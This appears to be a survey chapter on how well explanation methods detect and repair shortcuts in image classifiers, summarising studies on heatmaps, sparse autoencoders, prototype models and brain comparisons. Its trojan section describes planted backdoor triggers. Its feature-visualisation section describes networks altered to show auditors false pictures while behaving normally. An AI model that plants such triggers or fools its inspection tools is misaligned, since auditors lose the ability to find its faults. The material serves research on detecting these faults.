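A more direct test is to break a model on purpose. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this in four ways and tried a wide range of attribution methods on each fault. In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

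| Planted fault | Heatmaps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| A background that gives away the label | Marked the background | Undecided, with median ratings of 2 or 3 |
| Wrong labels on 10 per cent of the training images | Looked much the same whether an image's label was right or wrong | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Upper layers reset to random weights | Did not change for Guided Backpropagation and related methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
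| Images unlike the training data | Sometimes resembled those from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The researchers created the first fault by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell skies from bamboo forests 97 per cent of the time even with no animal in the picture. Heatmaps showed that it was relying on the backgrounds. Most testers of a dog classifier with a similar flaw said that the heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended the classifier. With the other three faults, testers could simply see that the model was naming the wrong breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on heatmaps in a task they know less about.

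A fault in the background is also easy to spot because the background fills most of the picture, and the researchers knew the fault was there. Finding a fault is harder for an auditor who doesn't already suspect one.

### When the tester does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later examined this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images changed more than 85 per cent of its answers to "pre-puberty", and as sound if it changed less than 10 per cent. They planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background in the same way.

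The table gives their results for the tag. Each number measures the similarity of two heatmaps, where identical heatmaps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The ideal map marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
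|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model with a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model with a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against sound model, image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion. An engineer who already suspects the tag can choose a tagged image and see the tag light up. But the second row shows that the tag also lights up considerably when the model ignores it, so she may wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. All four methods had this false alarm problem.

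The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Guided Backpropagation gives her nearly the same map for both models. The researchers conclude that the other methods also fail to alert her, but by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so those maps do differ. However, she has no fault-free version of her model for comparison, and the maps need not point to a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion for some explanations. It finds that they often contain information about a model's reliance on a shortcut, though people usually cannot see it. A program that compares maps might be able to use this information.

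A reviewer is more likely to see a tagged image if the tag is common. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the photographer's tag, so ten random pictures would include at least one tagged picture with a probability of $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. If only one picture in a hundred had the tag, the probability would be under 10 per cent. The tag's frequency may be part of the reason the horse classifier became a famous success for explanation methods.

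None of the attribution methods reliably detected the blurred background. Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms, but they missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. They can also only reveal a shortcut that somebody thinks to name.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 to 5. When nobody warned them about shortcuts, people without explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. People with any of the three kinds of explanation gave it 3, so the explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers did warn people, only those with concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

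### What people can learn from a heatmap

Whether people would recommend a model depends on their caution as well as their understanding of it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding alone by asking 1,150 people to predict a model's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images shown without explanations. While studying, some participants saw heatmaps, some saw no map, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the model.

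The researchers defined utility as the accuracy of people who had seen heatmaps divided by the accuracy of those who had not. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Task | Accuracy in the last round, no map | Accuracy in the last round, Grad-CAM | Utility of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relies on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two plant families, from their leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 1.05 to 1.13 |
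| Kit fox or red fox, with a model that often confuses them | 58.8% | 54.1% | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Heatmaps helped a great deal with the husky and wolf model, as they had in the original experiment by Ribeiro and his colleagues. They helped less with the leaves, where different methods worked best. None of the methods helped people predict when the model would confuse two kinds of fox, although this task is probably the closest of the three to what a developer of an accurate model needs to know.

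Colin and colleagues considered three reasons for the failure and found support for one, that the maps marked regions that looked very similar in both species of fox. If the maps highlight the ears of both foxes, a viewer can't tell which shape of ear the model associates with which species. The fox maps were no more complicated than the others, and no less faithful by a common measure, the drop in the class score when the pixels a map ranks highest are removed. The explanation based on similarity remains tentative because there were only three tasks.

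In the same study, methods with better faithfulness scores were, if anything, less useful to people. So developers who choose a method by its faithfulness score may end up with one that helps their users less.

Kim and colleagues found similar limits in *HIVE* (2021), a study with nearly 1,000 participants. They compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be easier to understand, two of which explain an answer by matching parts of the image to parts of training images. The explanations made participants trust predictions even when these were wrong, and did not help them enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the experiment presented the matching models unfairly, because participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and could not see how strongly each part had matched, which the model uses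 to reach its answer. This objection does not apply to the Grad-CAM result.

### Twelve hidden triggers

A trojan is a planted response to a particular trigger. For example, someone might train a network to answer "bullfrog" whenever a smiley face appears in the picture. The network works normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test is unlikely to expose the trojan. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans, whose triggers were small patches, changes of style such as a texture over the whole image, or ordinary objects.

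The researchers tested 16 attribution methods, which performed poorly even when given images containing the trigger. This made the test easier, since an auditor who has such images has already done most of the work of finding the fault.

Seven synthesis methods did better. These generate new images that produce a chosen response, as feature visualisation does, so they need no example of the trigger. If an image that strongly activates "bullfrog" contains yellow circles with eyes and a mouth, a person may guess that the trigger is a smiley face. Casper and colleagues added two methods of their own and measured success by whether people could pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly about half the time, compared with one time in eight by guessing. Choosing from a list is easier than thinking of the trigger unaided, and the researchers see much room for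 improvement. Entrants in a 2024 competition set a new record on the same benchmark, but finding trojans reliably remained difficult.

Trojans allow clean experiments because the researchers know exactly what they planted. Accidental faults may be weaker or more diffuse than a planted trigger, so success with trojans may overstate how well a method finds accidental faults.

### What an attribution score cannot determine

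Some of these failures might come from poor methods, which better engineering could fix. Others follow from what an attribution score measures, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves for a large family of methods.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for a set of baseline images. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players.

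Let $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j$ be the score that such a method gives to feature $j$ of image $x$, for a model $f$ and a baseline distribution $\mu$. Choose any score $\phi$ and any rule $g$ for how the output should respond to small changes in the feature. Then a model $f$ exists for which

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = \phi \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = g(x'_j) \ \text{ whenever } |x_j - x'_j| \le \delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ sets how small the changes must be. In words, the score places no limit on how the model behaves near the image.

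For example, suppose two models each take one feature, the brightness $t$ of a metal token on an X-ray, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the image. Model A outputs $t$. Model B outputs $3t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and $2-t$ above that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the image, so a complete method gives the token a score of 1 in both cases. But if the token gets slightly brighter, with $t = 1.1$, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.9. An auditor can therefore only guess from the score whether a brighter token raises the risk of a diagnosis.

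The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include such bends, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. It shows only that the score alone cannot rule out behaviour like model B's, not that trained networks usually behave that way. It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, which would correctly distinguish the two models at $t = 1$ but might mislead about larger changes. It is simpler for the auditor to change the brightness of the token, run the model again and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once someone has stated precisely what they want to know.

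*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even on very simple models. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 if two patches of an image are both visible and 0 otherwise. Removing either patch lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both. For separate scores $a$ and $b$ to add up to these drops, we would need $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a + b = 1$, which is impossible. Giving one score to the pair solves the problem, and the paper proposes a method that scores groups of features. But someone still has to find the right groups among the enormous number possible in a real photograph.

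### How a feature visualisation can mislead

Feature visualisation avoids the problem of the missing example, but its pictures can be misleading. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the visualisation of a unit showed an arbitrary picture, while the unit still responded normally to real photographs. This works because a network can learn to tell the synthetic images used in visualisation from photographs. One of their circuits switches its behaviour depending on which kind of image it receives.

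Such tampering requires access to the weights and a reason to deceive. A company facing an audit could have both, so an auditor should be careful about accepting visualisations as evidence of what a unit does. The researchers also found that ordinary networks process visualisations very differently from natural images, so a visualisation may mislead even without tampering.

The theoretical argument is more general. Suppose that a unit's response $f$ lies between 0 and 1, and that the visualisation shows the image $x^*$ for which $f(x^*) = 1$. For any other image $x$ and any value $v$ between 0 and 1, there is a function with the same maximum at $x^*$ and $f(x) = v$. Knowing what the unit likes best does not determine how it responds to anything else. To conclude more, one must assume something about the function. If its response can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between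 images, then

$$f(x) \ge 1 - L\,\lVert x - x^* \rVert$$

This lower bound is informative only for images close to $x^*$. A photograph from a hospital or a road is usually far from a synthetic picture, so the right-hand side is likely to be negative, and we already know that the response is never below 0. Geirhos and his co-authors show that visualisation is dependable only for very restricted kinds of function, which do not include neural networks in general. Like the attribution theorem, this result is about what a picture can guarantee. Real visualisations can still suggest the right idea, as they sometimes did in the trojan experiments, but the result does not show how often.

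### Sparse autoencoders and automated investigators

Researchers have responded by looking for better units to explain and by automating the search. Sparse autoencoders take the first approach. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each feature has a single meaning in models such as CLIP. The score is essentially the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. If two dog photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a car photograph has a similarity of 0.2 to each, a feature that responds only to the dogs scores 0.9, while a unit that responds equally to all three images scores $(0.9+0.2+0.2)/3$, or about 0.43. The autoencoders' features scored higher than the models' original units.

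A high score means that a feature is easy to name, not that the network relies on it or that retraining the autoencoder would produce it again. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on similar data could produce sharply different dictionaries for the same vision model. An auditor who finds a "hospital tag" feature in one dictionary might not find it in the next. The researchers reduced this instability by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations.

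They also built tests with known answers. One checks whether a dictionary recovers the directions that a classifier is known to use, and another checks whether it can separate concepts that the researchers deliberately mixed. Their constrained version did better than ordinary autoencoders. These tests measure the dictionary's quality, but an auditor must still notice the one suspicious feature among thousands. The surprising features that Dreyer and colleagues found in CLIP are promising leads, but like the horse tag, they come without a count of what the method missed.

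An automated agent can do more of the searching. Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced one called MAIA, built on a language model that can also process images, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). To explain a unit, MAIA looks at photographs that activate it strongly, proposes a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test the hypothesis, and revises it based on the results. For instance, if a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can take a photograph of a man wearing one and request a version without it.

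MAIA's descriptions of artificial units built to follow a chosen rule, such as responding to one object only when another is present, were about as good as those of human experts. But it sometimes favoured evidence for its first idea or drew conclusions from too few images, so a person still had to check its work.

Li and colleagues set a task closer to auditing in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). They built 130 models that depend on known attributes, in 18 categories, and asked an agent to identify each dependence. To test a hypothesis, the agent predicts which new images should score high or low, and it starts again if the model's actual scores don't match. This self-check significantly improved its results. The agent also identified dependences in CLIP and in a widely used object detector, but the full list of right answers for those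 models is unknown.

These agents address a weakness of the earlier experiments, in which people looked at a map but did not test their guesses about it. An agent turns a guess into a prediction and tests it on images outside the original data. The faults it can find still depend on which hypotheses it can propose and which images its generator can produce. It can easily vary a pasted object, but it may be unable to describe or generate the trace left by a particular scanner's compression.

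### Searching for failures without looking inside

Much of what the 2025 agent does requires only the model's scores on new images, so an auditor may not need to look inside the model at all. One alternative is slice discovery, which searches the test results for groups of similar images on which the model fails.

One such method, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), uses a separate model, trained on pictures and captions, to turn each test image into a list of numbers. It then groups images with similar numbers and similar errors, and looks for a phrase that describes each group. On 1,235 planted weaknesses, Domino correctly identified the group in 36 per cent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the group's exact name in 35 per cent of settings.

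The two tasks are too different to compare directly, although these figures look no better than the trojan results. Domino searched without a list of options, and its evaluation included a count of its failures. Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could use this kind of output by giving 15 participants groups of images found by two such methods. The groups offered some benefit over a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty turning them into correct hypotheses about the model.

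Slice discovery needs labelled images on which the model fails. In the hospital mark example, a method could in principle group the model's ten errors, but only if the separate model represents images with the small corner mark differently from those without it. If the mark appeared on every sick patient's image and no healthy patient's, there would be no errors to group, so even the best method would find nothing.

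A heatmap could still highlight the corner in that case, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder could still respond to it. This is the best argument for looking inside the model, because such clues can appear before the model has made a mistake. The auditor would then erase the mark and run the model again, which requires no access to the weights.

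## Once a fault is found, can the model be repaired or built to be readable?

Researchers often compare repairs on Waterbirds, a set of images with a deliberate fault. Sagawa and colleagues made it in 2019 by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land.

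| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that identified birds only by the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95 per cent) right, but every image in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

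*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three pretrained models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up this shortcut in its experiments, though the researchers could not explain why. The results below therefore depend on the model as well as the repair.

### Penalising the wrong region

If a developer can mark where the shortcut lies, she can train the model not to use that region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Training minimises

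$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \left( m_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual error on the labels, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $m_i$ is 1 if pixel $x_i$ lies in the marked region and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the kind of gradient that some attribution maps display, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For Waterbirds, the developer would mark everything outside the bird.

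In 2020, Rieger and colleagues tested this penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in the corner. The shade of the patch indicated the label in training but not in testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from about 60 to 99 per cent. It did not help when the colour of the digit itself indicated the label, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

Marking every image takes a lot of work, but *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) found that relatively few rough boxes around the objects were enough. Accuracy improved for some models, especially when the shortcut was strong. For Waterbirds, *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) used CLIP's heatmap for "a photo of a bird" instead of boxes. This helps less when the heatmap misses the bird.

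The penalty also shares the weaknesses of heatmaps. A gradient near zero shows only that tiny changes to the background have almost no effect on the model's output. Replacing a forest background with sea may still change the output.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a faulty classifier may have learned more about birds than its mistakes suggest. They trained a ResNet-50 on images like those in Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent. When they tested it on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, it reached 93.7 per cent. Even a network trained only on images where the background matched the bird improved from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds,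 but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

Suppose the last layer computes $s = w_b b + w_g g$ and classifies the image as a waterbird if $s$ is positive. Let $b$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $g$ be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the weights are $w_b = 1$ and $w_g = 1.2$, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and is misclassified. Changing the weights to 1.5 and 0.1 raises the score to $1.5 - 0.1 = 1.4$, which corrects the error. Real networks have many more features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a bird part and a background part.

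Their repair has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the training images in the usual way.
2. Take a smaller set of images with labels for both bird and background, and drop images at random until the four groups are the same size.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the network's features for these images, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.
4. Repeat this with ten random balanced selections and average the weights.

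This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, but that average weights the groups by their share of the training images, where the background is nearly always a reliable cue. The developer needs to know what the shortcut is and have images that break the pattern, but does not need to know how the network represents the shortcut.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a similar gain on Waterbirds and also tests the repair on photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut is a coloured patch beside the lesion. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on harmless lesions without one fell significantly. The researchers question whether the repair removes all the unwanted features. In the example above, the background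 feature is still in the network with a weight of 0.1, and anyone training another classifier on the same features could give it a large weight again.

### Removing parts of CLIP

CLIP can sort birds without any training on Waterbirds. It turns the photograph and sentences such as "An image of a waterbird" into vectors, and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Each attention layer in its image encoder has several heads, which perform the attention operation side by side with different weights. Because the layers add up their outputs, the photograph's vector is, somewhat simplified, a sum

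$$v = v_{\text{other}} + \sum_l \sum_h c_{l,h}$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to look for attention heads that carry information about the background. They found that only the last four attention layers make a large direct contribution, which left 64 heads to examine in the ViT-L version of CLIP. For each head, a program searched 3,498 sentences for those that best explained how the head's contribution varied between images. For one head, it chose "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", among others. The researchers read these lists and marked the heads that dealt with location. They then replaced each marked head's contribution with its average over many images, so that the contribution no longer varied with the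 background.

The table gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent. As a control, the researchers removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

| Version of CLIP | Original | Ten random heads removed, best of five | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

For ViT-L, removing the location heads gained 25 percentage points, 15 more than the best random removal, which is good evidence that the heads' labels are meaningful. The repaired ViT-H still did worse than chance on one group, possibly because the sum covers only direct contributions, so a removed head may already have passed information about the background to a later layer. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that many heads have no clear role. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) continues this work by separating the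 heads that carry information about the species from those that carry information about the background.

### Deleting features found by a sparse autoencoder

A head may mix several kinds of information, so deleting a single feature from a sparse autoencoder should be more precise than deleting a whole head. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried this on a smaller version of CLIP. They compared each feature's average activation on images with and without the unwanted background, and set the feature to zero if the difference exceeded a threshold chosen on separate images.

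The repair raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent. Allowing accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent raised it to 36.6 per cent. The repair also needs background labels, and a developer who has those could retrain the last layer instead.

The same method worked much better against typographic attacks, in which a word such as "tiger" written on a picture of something else makes CLIP label the picture "tiger". Deleting 495 of 49,152 features raised accuracy on one set of such pictures from 54 to 79 per cent and lowered it on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features, such as backgrounds, become entangled with others as they pass through the layers.

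Other experiments also suggest that the information is spread out. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time. Suppressing a feature everywhere in the image lowered the score for the correct class by only about 0.1 on average, and suppressing it only where it was most active had almost no effect.

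A deletion may not be reproducible either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, deleted a feature from a vision model and, separately, its closest match from an autoencoder trained from a different random start. Let $\delta$ and $\delta'$ be the resulting changes in the model's output. Li counted the two deletions as equivalent if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

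which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. Depending on the model and layer, 12 to 70 per cent of the pairs passed. A developer who retrains her autoencoder therefore cannot assume that deleting the matching "water" feature will have the same effect.

A milder option than deleting features is to strengthen or weaken them, which researchers call steering. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that accuracy falls if the change is too large. The developer also has to know what each feature means, which people in that study had to judge by looking at the images.

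### Searching a skin-cancer model for the wrong criteria

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemanticLens, a tool that automates much of this naming. It collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops them to the relevant part, runs the crops through a model such as CLIP, and averages the resulting vectors. Because CLIP places words and images in the same space, a developer can then type "watermark" and find the neurons whose average vectors are closest to that word. The developer can also list the concepts a model should and should not use, and check which neurons match either list. Neurons that match neither need a closer look.

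The researchers applied this to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, unusual colours, a large diameter and changes over time (the ABCDE rule). Some neurons responded to signs of this kind, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to rulers, plasters or reddish skin, and the network relied strongly on the last two as evidence against melanoma.

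Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-last layer. In the other, they removed images with these artefacts from the training data and retrained the network on images with artefacts pasted in at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images. To check whether the network still relied on the artefacts, the researchers added rulers, plasters and a red tint to test images. With the red tint, the network with deleted neurons still lost more than 20 per cent of its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

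In this case, the analysis of the neurons identified which data to change, and most of the improvement came from the new data. A developer who already knows the shortcut can skip the analysis. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a network that reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5 per cent on Waterbirds after training on the same birds with many generated backgrounds. The developer may not need to label the backgrounds of the training images. An older method, Just Train Twice, trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 86.7 per cent.

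Just Train Twice relies on the model's mistakes, so, like slice discovery, it cannot help if the shortcut holds for every training image. Interpretability is more useful in that case, and when the developer has no balanced data or cannot retrain, as with CLIP's location heads. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) groups a model's explanations to find irrelevant features in knee X-rays and skin photographs, then corrects the model without anyone marking the affected images. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy without lowering overall accuracy. The developer still has to test any repair on altered images, as Dreyer and colleagues did.

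### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid this situation altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a user can't tell whether it is wrong in her case. Heatmaps may also leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical.

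Rudin considers the common belief that readable models are less accurate largely a myth. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be readable. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well.

Her best evidence comes from tables of data, such as criminal records, whereas an interpretable vision model still needs a deep network to process the pixels. If such a model is also less accurate, a hospital has to weigh readability against additional wrong diagnoses. London raises this objection to requiring explanations in medicine.

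### How prototype and concept bottleneck models reach an answer

Rudin's group offered a solution for images in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). Their model, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. Convolutional layers first turn the photograph into a grid of vectors. The model compares each vector $z$ with a set of prototypes, ten per species, using the similarity

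$$\text{sim}(z,p) = \log \frac{\|z-p\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $p$ is a prototype and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. A squared distance of 0.25 gives a similarity of about 1.6, and a squared distance of 4 gives about 0.2. The model keeps the best match for each prototype, and the score for a species is a weighted sum of these matches. During training, each prototype moves to the nearest vector from a real training image of its species, so the model can show the user which patch it used for comparison.

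On a benchmark of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and slightly more accurate with some older networks.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on the same birds in 2020. The final layer of these models predicts the species from scores for 112 named properties. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that score, and the final layer then recomputes the species. The best version was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for an ordinary network. When the researchers trained the final layer separately from the rest, accuracy was about 76 per cent.

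People had labelled the properties of these birds, but doing the same for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be expensive. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues avoided the labelling by having a language model suggest the concepts and using CLIP to score them. Their model reached 72 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, about four percentage points less than the standard network.

A bottleneck may also reduce reliance on the background. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The concept bottleneck models misidentified about half of the birds, compared with more than 60 per cent for the ordinary network, so relying on the background still caused many errors.

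### When prototypes and concepts mislead

A prototype can look convincing to a person even when the network is matching something else. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues changed a photograph almost invisibly, and ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly. When they trained the model on data in which some species' photographs had been heavily compressed, traces of the compression also affected the matches. The box the model draws around a match can be wrong too, because a vector late in a convolutional network depends on a much larger part of the photograph than the box covers.

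Concept scores have a similar problem, called leakage, in which a score carries information besides the property it is named after. Suppose a bottleneck model gives a landbird a webbed-feet score of 0.05 on land and 0.25 on water. A user would interpret both scores as "no webbed feet". But if the final layer computes $20 \times \text{score} - 3$ and answers "waterbird" when the result is positive, it gets −2 for the first image and 2 for the second. The background has therefore changed the model's answer to "waterbird" through the webbed-feet score. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but it may lower accuracy. Margeloiu and colleagues also found in 2021 that the image regions that influenced a concept score often did not correspond to the concept.

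COMiX, a classifier by Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), tries to make the link between regions and answers exact. For any one image, its network's layers multiply out to a single matrix, from which each pixel's contribution to a feature can be calculated. COMiX first makes a tentative guess from the most similar training image, then selects the features that best distinguish that class. For each feature, the label of the training image with the closest value counts as one vote. The researchers prove that the explanation is sufficient for the answer, but they assume that every feature votes for the tentative guess. The proof doesn't cover cases in which the features disagree, where a user would probably need an explanation most.

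A readable model can also learn a shortcut. If ProtoPNet were trained on Waterbirds, one of its prototypes might be a patch of sea, which would be easy to spot. In 2022, Bontempelli and colleagues developed a way to correct such a model. A person marks the prototypes that show a confounder, and further training penalises the network for relying on anything similar. She doesn't have to label the background of every image, but she can identify a bad prototype only if the patch she sees shows what the network is actually matching.

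## What have vision models and neuroscience learned from each other?

Decades before anyone trained a deep network, neuroscientists were studying what single neurons in the visual system respond to. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of cats shown spots, bars and edges. The neurons they called simple cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also preferred one angle, but kept responding when the edge moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

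In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this idea into the Neocognitron, a network that learned to recognise simple handwritten characters. It alternated layers of S-cells, which detected a pattern in a given place, with layers of C-cells, which responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did. Convolutional networks follow the same plan, with filters acting as simple cells and pooling as complex cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten postcodes, using much the same method developers use now. The layout of these networks draws heavily on studies of the cat's brain, but training determines what the filters detect, so researchers have to measure whether the filters resemble anything in a brain.

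### How to compare a network with a brain

Most comparisons concern the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. It runs from V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some respond to whole objects such as faces. The usual comparison has four steps:

1. Show an animal a large set of images and record each neuron's average response to every image.
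2. Run the same images through the network and save the activations of one layer.
3. On some of the images, find the weighted sum of those activations that best matches each neuron's responses.
4. Use the weighted sum to predict the responses to the remaining images, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

For neuron $n$ and image $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat r_n(x) = b_n + \sum_k w_{nk}\,a_k(x)$$

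where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$, and step 3 sets the weights $w_{nk}$ and the constant $b_n$. The sum can mix many units because nobody expects one unit to correspond to one neuron. Researchers usually allow nothing more complicated than a sum, since a very flexible map could learn to recognise objects by itself, and a good prediction would then reveal little about the layer.

A neuron also responds slightly differently each time it receives the same image, so even a perfect model could not predict the recordings exactly. A common correction divides the squared correlation between predictions and recordings by the neuron's reliability $\rho_n$, the share of variation in its average responses that comes from the images and not from noise:

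$$\text{score}_n = \frac{\text{corr}(\hat r_n, \bar r_n)^2}{\rho_n}, \qquad \rho_n = \frac{2c_n}{1+c_n}$$

Here $\bar r_n$ is the average recorded response, and $c_n$ is the correlation between the averages of two halves of the repeated showings. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. If the predictions also correlate with the recordings at 0.6, the model explains 36 per cent of all the variation but $0.36/0.75$, or 48 per cent, of the variation that any model could explain.

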